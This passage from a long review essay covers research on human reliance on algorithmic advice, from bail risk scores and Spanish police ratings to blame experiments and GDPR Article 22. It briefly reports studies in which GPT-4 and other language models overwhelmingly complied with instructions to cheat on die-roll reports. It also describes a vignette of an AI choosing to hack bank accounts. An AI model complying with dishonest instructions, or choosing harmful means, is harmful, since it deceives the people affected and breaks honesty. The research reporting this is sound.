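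Holbrook and colleagues also didn't test whether people would have deferred as much to a human partner. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) made that comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, where 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with help from an AI or a human analyst. Reliance depended on how hard the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent, so some apparent deference to machines is probably deference to any adviser who seems expert.

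Their main finding was that reliance on AI doesn't simply rise or fall with knowledge of it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. These were members of the public too, but the pattern is worrying for an organisation that is introducing AI quickly. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If so, at least half of users at any time have had the system for six months or less. Many may already know a good deal about AI, and most will never approve a strike. But a short course that makes new users comfortable with the software could leave them trusting it more than they did before.

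Armed forces could study their own officers in peacetime exercises. The organisers know which targets are real, so they could include a school that the database lists as a barracks and count how many officers notice. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The exercise would have to run at the pace of a real operation, since an officer who catches the school when reviewing ten targets a day might miss it among several hundred.

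## How judges, prison staff and officials treat algorithmic recommendations

Researchers know far more about how judges respond to software than about how soldiers do, because some American courts record both the risk score's recommendation and the judge's order. When the recommendation was to release someone without bail, the typical Kentucky judge departed from it about two-thirds of the time. Spanish police officers keep about 95% of the risk ratings that software gives to victims of domestic violence. In both places, the software only advises and a person decides.

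### Bail judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the person can leave jail before trial, and often requires money bail. In Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant, scores them on a checklist of things like missed court dates and pending cases, and phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes. From March 2011, scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and the judge heard only the risk level.

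Until June 2011, a defendant's risk level came with no recommendation about bail. A new state law then recommended no money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. A judge who still wanted to set money bail had to give a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Judges often overrode the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge spared only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants from money bail. The share of these defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

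The recommendation still changed many decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 Kentucky cases to compare defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, for whom the law recommended nothing. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the high-risk group. Releases rose by only four points, probably because many defendants had already paid bail and gone home before the change.

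Out of 100 such defendants, about 31 would have avoided money bail anyway, 15 avoided it because of the reform and 54 still faced it. The reform therefore led judges to follow the recommendation in about 15 of the 69 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, or 22%. The agreement rate of 46% overstates the reform's influence about threefold because it includes the 31 defendants who would have avoided money bail anyway.

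Part of the 15-point rise may come from the law's other change, which required judges to consider the risk level. This had been optional, but Albright estimates that judges were already doing it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

Legislators, not the software, chose that cut-off. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had previously spared only 32% from money bail. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. So a judge who overrode the recommendation may have accepted the software's estimate of a defendant's risk but disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to take.

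### Cover for a mistake

Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so it is odd that a recommendation based only on risk level raised the share who avoided money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly for the judge. In a simple model, the judge sets money bail when:

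*chance of misconduct × blame for leniency > chance of detention × cost of detaining*

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and the judge would suffer 30 units of blame for it. Leniency then has an expected loss of 3 for the judge. If money bail has a 40% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, at a loss of 5 units to the judge, its expected loss is 2, so the judge sets it. Now suppose a recommendation to be lenient halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature. The expected loss from leniency falls to 1.5, and the judge drops money bail, although nobody has learned anything new about the defendant.

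Officials who go against a recommendation can face more blame if the decision turns out badly. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Elections seem to create similar pressure to follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did little for public safety.

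Some of Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from a statute and they thought they owed the legislature some deference, whether or not anybody would blame them for departing from it. In Hobbes's terms, advice from a lawmaker falls somewhere between counsel and command. Albright's results count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they inform judges, but they can't distinguish fear of blame from respect for the law.

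### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who rejects two-thirds of recommendations is clearly making decisions, but they could be bad ones. Albright cites an estimate that leaving bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. If that is right, judges who override the algorithm may be keeping many people in jail without reducing crime.

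It is difficult to check whether judges make better release decisions than an algorithm. When a judge releases someone, researchers can see whether that person misses court or is arrested again, but they can't see what a detained person would have done if released. Any judge can also reduce missed court dates and new arrests by detaining more people, so a fair test has to compare the judge with an algorithm that releases the same number.

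In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method that accounts for the missing outcomes and applied it to bail decisions in an American city. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. These judges resemble Dr Bell, the imaginary doctor who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate.

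The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They may have had information that the algorithm didn't use, such as that a defendant had just found a job. A court that could identify these judges might let them keep the power to override the algorithm and restrict that power for other judges, though it would be hard to explain to a defendant why only some judges may depart from the score.

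In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that about 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release defendants, while 22% followed more than 70%. A judge's age, area and previous occupation helped to predict this, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with the factors they could observe. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many people as judges who seldom did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups were equally likely to reoffend, which suggests that the stricter judges' extra detentions did not improve public safety.

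Judges' sentencing decisions are harder to evaluate than their bail decisions, because judges are supposed to consider more than risk when sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where judges see a risk assessment when sentencing people for felonies. According to the American Constitution Society, the median Virginia judge diverted about 40% of the people whom the assessment recommended for diversion from jail or prison. The assessment changed sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

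They trace part of this to systematic departures that suggest judges had other aims. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges were lenient towards young defendants, even though these defendants are more likely to reoffend. Many people think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. A judge who acts on this belief will look incompetent if researchers measure only reoffending. Like Zeiser's recruiter, the judge has values that the ranking leaves out. This defence is weaker for bail, where the legal aim is to get defendants back to court and protect the public at the lowest possible bail.

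*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes what they call the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects real judges' decisions. In randomly selected cases in Wisconsin, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which rates how likely someone is to miss court or commit a new crime, and flags the risk of violence. A fixed formula combined these ratings with other information, including how much risk the area tolerates, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. Seeing the assessment and recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

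A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail significantly more accurate. It also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made those decisions less accurate. The language model was far weaker than those available in 2026, so that part of the result may be out of date.

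The Wisconsin result does not necessarily contradict the finding that an algorithm beats 90% of judges, because the two studies tested different algorithms in different courts, and the Wisconsin court may have had good judges. The Wisconsin estimate for the score alone is also less direct, since the score never decided a case by itself in the trial. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. The researchers there could see all the information that judges had, so they can more easily rule out that judges were responding to something missing from the analysis.

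### Departures that favour some groups

Judges who override a score no more often than their colleagues can still do so unfairly. The Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), a research centre, examined 251,917 arraignments in New York City from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment estimates whether a person will return to court, and recommends releasing some people on their own recognisance, meaning on a promise to come back. The centre's summary, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, shows what judges did in violent felony cases where the assessment had recommended such release.

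| Defendant | Released on own recognisance | Bail or detention |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 39% |
| White | 43% | 29% |

Most of the remaining defendants, nearly 30% of each group, presumably got supervised release. The racial gap is therefore almost entirely in who was released on a promise to return to court and who had to pay bail or stay in jail.

The centre links this gap to judges giving too much weight to certain risk factors correlated with race. For example, judges were more likely to accept a recommendation to release someone who had no earlier warrants, although the assessment already took criminal history into account. Raz warns against this double counting in his account of authority. A defendant's record lowers the chance of a favourable recommendation, and then lowers the chance that the judge will follow one. Anwar and colleagues also found that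 judges who departed from recommendations often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the assessment did. In their data, racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the advice more.

A racial gap can also open without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. Stevenson, the first to study the Kentucky reform, found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after it. Once she accounted for these differences between courts, the reform had no further effect on racial disparities. A recommendation that judges may ignore can help defendants in one county more than those in another, and the racial makeup of the two groups may differ.

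Some judges seem to use risk scores more to support decisions they already want to make than as advice. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites a high score when detaining one person and ignores a low score when detaining another would have a middling rate of accepting recommendations, even though the scores influenced neither decision.

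### Police and prisons in Spain

VioGén, which Spain launched in 2007, rates how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to suffer it again. The rating comes from a questionnaire covering details such as whether the attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour. Women with higher ratings get more protection, including police patrols near their homes and access to a shelter. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, with about 85% of the women rated as facing little risk.

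The often-repeated 95% acceptance rate for VioGén may be right, but it seems to come from one measurement rather than several independent ones. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases even though they could raise it by hand. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System* gives the same number. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had to reverse engineer the system from outside because the ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit. Officials also gave the figure to the New York Times a decade after the study.

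According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The ratings still have some value. If they were unrelated to risk and 85% of all women assessed had low ratings, about 83 of the 98 victims should have had one. The actual number was 55, so the women with higher ratings were in more danger, even with extra protection. This is only a rough check, because the 85% figure is from a later date. But most of the victims were still women the police had reason to think fairly safe, and an officer who never questions a low rating can't prevent those deaths.

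An officer can also influence a rating before seeing it. If a woman answers hesitantly, the officer has to decide whether "he pushed me once" counts as a yes. An officer who thinks she is in danger may record answers that produce a high rating, and one who doubts her may record answers that produce a low one. Neither then needs to change the rating, so counting overrides does not reveal their influence.

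Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and about 750 people use it daily. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* notes that staff can disagree with it, but that their assessments seem to match it in the great majority of cases. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement when they use VioGén and RisCanvi. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence for this, since experienced staff might have reached the same conclusions alone.

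In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and lay people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The tool made their predictions more accurate, so people who adjust their predictions towards such a tool's risk score aren't necessarily abandoning good judgement. The professionals considered the tool useful for training and for checking difficult cases, but didn't want a fully automated system.

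Outside Catalonia, prison staff consult an even older formula, a table of ten risk factors, when they decide whether to grant prisoners temporary leave. In 1993 the justice ministry commissioned a psychologist, Miguel Clemente, to build it after the murder of three girls in Alcàsser. One of the killers had escaped while on leave. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) found more than 200 provincial court decisions from 2024 that cited the table as a compelling reason to grant or refuse leave. A judge hearing an appeal should review the prison's decision independently, but if both rely on the same table, an error in it can go uncorrected.

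### Poland's unemployed

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A person's profile determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third, where they had less chance of getting help.

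HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Unemployed people couldn't easily contest it either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal and blurred the criteria for giving out help.

Staff used the profiles for reasons other than trust. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their day-to-day work, and 80% thought the system should change. A clerk may check a profile, conclude that it is wrong and still leave it in place because of the rules. This isn't automation bias, and a course on the limits of algorithms wouldn't help the clerk. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament should have set out in law what data the system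 could use. The government eventually decided to scrap it.

### Why judges depart and officials mostly don't

Albright's theory of blame explains much of judges' behavior but fits the Spanish police less well. An officer who leaves a low rating in place may be blamed if the woman is later killed, but nobody blames an officer for protecting her too carefully. If officers cared only about avoiding blame, they would often raise ratings, much as judges set money bail for low-risk defendants.

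One difference is that caution creates more work for police officers than for judges. A judge who keeps someone in jail doesn't have to house or guard them, but an officer who raises a rating commits the police to patrols and regular checks. A low rating from the software spares officers this work and gives them some protection from blame if something goes wrong, so they have two reasons to accept it. In Kentucky, the recommendation gave judges similar protection when they were lenient, but leniency saved them very little work.

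Judges are also harder to direct than clerks or police officers, who have supervisors and procedures and are much less free to reject a policy because they dislike it. Anwar and colleagues note that courts generally can't require judges to follow a risk assessment, and *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use these tools, reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from advice to release people as much as 66% of the time. Giving judges as little freedom as clerks would raise acceptance rates and, on the evidence about bail, might reduce unnecessary jailing, but it would also remove the discretion that the best tenth of judges use well.

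All of these systems are advisory, so calling a system advisory doesn't show how much the person contributes. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could change the outcome, but most didn't know enough to do it well. Some Polish clerks may have known that a profile was wrong but been unable to do much about it. On the conditional view, the judges are responsible for careless overrides because they had the power to change the outcome, whereas much of the responsibility for a wrong profile belongs to whoever wrote the rules that kept the clerks from changing it.

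## How people assign responsibility between adviser and decider

If a judge releases a defendant on a program's advice and the defendant commits another crime, the public may blame the judge, the program or both. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) surveyed about 400 Americans about such cases, using real COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. In one survey, a judge took advice from an AI program or another judge and always followed it. In the other, an AI program or a human judge made the bail decision alone. Participants rated how much they agreed, for example, that the adviser or decision-maker deserved blame, should compensate the victims, or had the authority to prevent further crimes.

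Participants gave AI programs and humans similar amounts of blame, liability and causal responsibility, both as advisers and as deciders. The differences mostly concerned duties. Participants were more willing to say that a human had the task, the authority and the skills to protect defendants or prevent crimes. They also praised human deciders more than AI deciders.

Lima and colleagues compared AI advisers with human advisers and AI deciders with human deciders, and different people answered the two surveys. They didn't compare advisers with deciders, so their results don't show that people blame an adviser as much as a decider. The first survey also covered only the adviser, so it can't show whether the advice took any blame off the judge who followed it.

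### Punishing people who take advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested with real money whether advice changes how harshly people are punished for their choices. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Before choosing, some read advice from GPT-4 or from a person, recommending either the selfish or the generous option. Another 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

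| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous, from AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from AI or from a person made no significant difference.

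The evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For people who had followed selfish advice, the average was 38 with a human adviser and 36 with an AI. On average, the evaluators treated advice as a partial excuse but left most of the responsibility with the person who chose. This fits better with the view that recommending differs in kind from deciding than with the view that an accepted recommendation is already a decision.

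But the decision-makers had only two options and understood both, so they easily met the epistemic condition, while a doctor looking at a ranking with hidden weights may not meet it. The evaluators also had no way to punish the adviser, which may have kept their attention on the decision-maker.

### Who chose and who acted

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided. About 160 British and American participants read a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI chose the goal as well. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI deserved.

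| What the AI chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In an experiment about a theft, participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, and letting it choose the goal too made almost no further difference. The AI carried out the theft in every version, so participants were responding to who made the choices. A ranking program also chooses means, in a sense, when a doctor wants to treat a patient's depression and the program puts one drug first. People might therefore blame the program for a bad drug even if the doctor had to approve it.

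In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person hacked the accounts. Participants tended to see the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had made the same decision or done the same thing. This suggests that a person who carries out an AI's bad idea, such as the doctor, probably wouldn't get the leniency that people show an AI for carrying out a person's.

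When a further version of the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants judged the developer an important cause and the user less of one, but their judgement of the AI didn't change. Many experiments on blame leave out the developer and the organisation that bought the software, so they may overstate how much blame people would put on the user.

### When the machine leaves only one option

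Critics of approval steps say that someone who can only accept what a machine offers isn't really deciding. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in that position feel responsible. Their 274 participants supervised a self-flying delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six, or only four, two or one because an AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

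In the first nine videos, the AI always left a correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. People with one action also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were about the same in every group. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change either, though their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

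The group with one action could accept the AI's choice or do nothing, which is very similar to Southside's approval step. They did nothing in only about 3% of cases. However, the AI in this experiment removed options rather than ranking them, while a doctor who sees three drugs in order can still click any of them. If doctors are like these participants, they will feel responsible for the prescription even if they always click the top drug.

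In the last video, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people with several useless actions available felt more responsible for it than people with one. Having a choice seems to have mattered more to them than whether it could change anything. An organisation could exploit this by adding a second useless button, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

There may be a more reasonable explanation. People with only one action made fewer mistakes in the first nine videos than the other three groups, because that action was always safe. The other groups made mistakes at similar rates, and some of them may have felt responsible at the end because they remembered drones they had crashed earlier through their own bad choices.

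### Sharing responsibility with an AI

People can hold an AI partly responsible even when it only gives warnings. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to judge a driver whose car had an AI assistant. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The assistant either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate, which made no difference to the ratings. When the car crashed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and the AI's was 47 points higher. The driver was still rated much more responsible than the AI.

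People gave the AI credit more readily than blame. When the driver avoided the crash, having the assistant on raised the AI's responsibility rating by 137 points, and participants held the AI and the driver about equally responsible.

The same participants described the assistant as a tool, which is odd because people don't usually hold tools responsible. In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device, and participants held the device no more responsible for a crash when it was on than when it was off. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the device was on. The researchers treat this drop as no effect because it wasn't statistically significant in their main analysis, but the follow-up was also smaller than the original study. Calling a device "AI" clearly changed how people judged the device, but it is less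 clear that it changed how they judged the driver.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In each scenario, a team of two at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as turning down loan applicants from a protected group, and nobody could tell which member was at fault. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they had to imagine being that team member, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

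The effect seems to occur because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, or publicly commit to their analysis beforehand, but the effect appeared in all four.

The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Longin's team compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who had none, while Nyilasy's compared an AI colleague with a human one. An AI may take some responsibility off a person, but less than another person would. If a hospital replaces a second doctor with an AI, the remaining doctor may therefore get more of the blame, even if that doctor's work hasn't changed.

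### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also behave worse when they act through a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had Americans report ten private rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

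| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine. The less exactly participants had to say what they wanted, the more of them cheated, probably because they never had to tell the machine to lie. Part of the drop in honesty may come from how cheating was counted. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so anyone who moved it one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead.

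The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine or a person received them. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, whether the instructions were for a machine or a person, with no clear difference between them. When ordered to cheat fully, about half of the people refused, although they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly complied. Those models are now old, so the figures for obedience may not hold for current ones.

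With a ranked recommendation, the person decides after the machine has given its ranking. With delegation, the person gives an instruction first and the machine then acts. Adding an approval step would give the person the final decision again. If the machine was about to report a die roll of two as a six, they would see this and have to accept the lie or stop it. Köbis and colleagues didn't test an approval step. If it made people more honest, that would be a reason to use one besides catching the machine's errors.

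It might not work for rankings, where the wrongdoing is seldom so obvious. A manager could set a hiring program to favour applicants who would accept lower pay and approve its top candidate every time, without having to say that older applicants should be rejected.

### Jurors and doctors who reject AI advice

Legal scholars had warned that juries in malpractice cases would punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 Americans. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.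 A low rating suggests that a jury would be more likely to find the doctor liable.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with new groups. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
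|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the standard and unusual doses each scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI raised the score more than following normal medical practice did.

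By 2023, agreeing with the AI raised the American participants' ratings of a doctor by only 0.42 points. Part of the drop may come from a slight change in the question's wording, but people may also have become less impressed by an AI's support as they got to know the technology. In the newer experiment, all three groups (the third was ordinary Germans) judged accepting and rejecting the unusual advice about equally, so a doctor gained no clear protection by rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

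People may hold a radiologist more responsible for missing something when an AI found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In every version of one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

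It may be fair to judge the radiologist more harshly in the last version. The AI's alert gave the radiologist a reason to look again, so there was less excuse for not knowing. How much less depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Jurors don't know this unless somebody tells them, and Bernstein thinks many people assume AI gets everything right. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the version where both had missed the bleeding, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

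The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's workflow matters. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alert. Only 74 of 140 (53%) did so when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the alert. Participants were more lenient in the second case even though the radiologist had missed the bleeding twice, presumably because two readings look more careful than one. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect doctors in court as well as encourage them to think for themselves.

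All these experiments simplify real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, although the two sides negotiate with a jury's likely verdict in mind. Every story in the experiments begins with a harmed patient. When a doctor rightly overrides an AI, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit, so juries mostly see the overrides that went wrong.

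In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, concludes that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, which leads to unnecessary scans, tests and worry for patients. A radiologist who is almost certain that an alert is false risks little personally by ordering another scan, but could be sued for dismissing the alert. The Kentucky bail judges were in a similar position, since they could reduce the blame for a mistake by following a recommendation.

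### Blame that people assign and blame that people deserve

None of these experiments can establish who deserves blame. Lima and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish being responsible from being held responsible, and people can hold the wrong party responsible. Longin's participants assigned responsibility to something they considered a tool. The drone supervisors may have felt responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented. If public opinion determined who deserves blame, a company could reduce its share by describing its software as more independent than it is.

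Public opinion is still relevant, because philosophers also appeal to what people would naturally say about imagined cases, such as the weak king who signs whatever his minister puts in front of him. If most people disagreed with the philosophers about such a case, an argument built on it would be weaker. The evaluators in the punishment experiment left most of the responsibility with people who had followed advice. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the adviser had in effect decided, because the evaluators spent a few minutes on a simple choice and never heard the arguments on the other side.

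The blame people expect can also change how they act, whether or not they would deserve it. Someone who feels that a crash wouldn't be their fault may watch the drone less closely, although Faas and colleagues found that their participants stayed engaged throughout. A doctor who expects a jury to punish disagreement with the AI has a reason to accept advice that seems wrong. Doctors could then accept the AI's advice more often without the AI getting any better, and they would catch fewer of its errors. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by keeping a record of the AI's false alarms to show a jury.

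## Where civil and medical law draws the line

A jury judges one recommendation after it has gone wrong. Laws on data protection, AI and medical devices apply before then, so lawmakers have had to define in general terms when a recommendation counts as a decision. Under some of these laws, that depends on what a person does with the software's output, and under others on how much the output affects the result, however carefully the person reviews it.

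### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. In practice, this bans organisations from automating such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must offer safeguards, such as letting the person request human intervention and contest the result.

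A website that automatically refuses a loan application is a standard example. If an employee reads the application and refuses it, Article 22 doesn't apply. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would also put Southside, the imaginary hospital where doctors approve every order unread, outside Article 22.

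The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court sided with the drivers because Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it. The leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase data she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

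The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit. A German court had found that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if scoring didn't count as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't properly explain the refusal because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

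This is the closest any of these laws comes to treating an accepted ranking as a decision. The judges treated the score itself as the decision, and since software plainly produced the score by itself, they did not need to ask what the bank's staff did.

The problem with acceptance rates also applies to the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Suppose Bank A refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores and Bank B refuses 60. SCHUFA's score is probably a decision when it goes to Bank A and may not be when it goes to Bank B, although SCHUFA has done the same work for both. The court didn't say what percentage would be enough. Bank A's refusal rate also doesn't show how much the score influenced its staff, who might have refused most of those people anyway.

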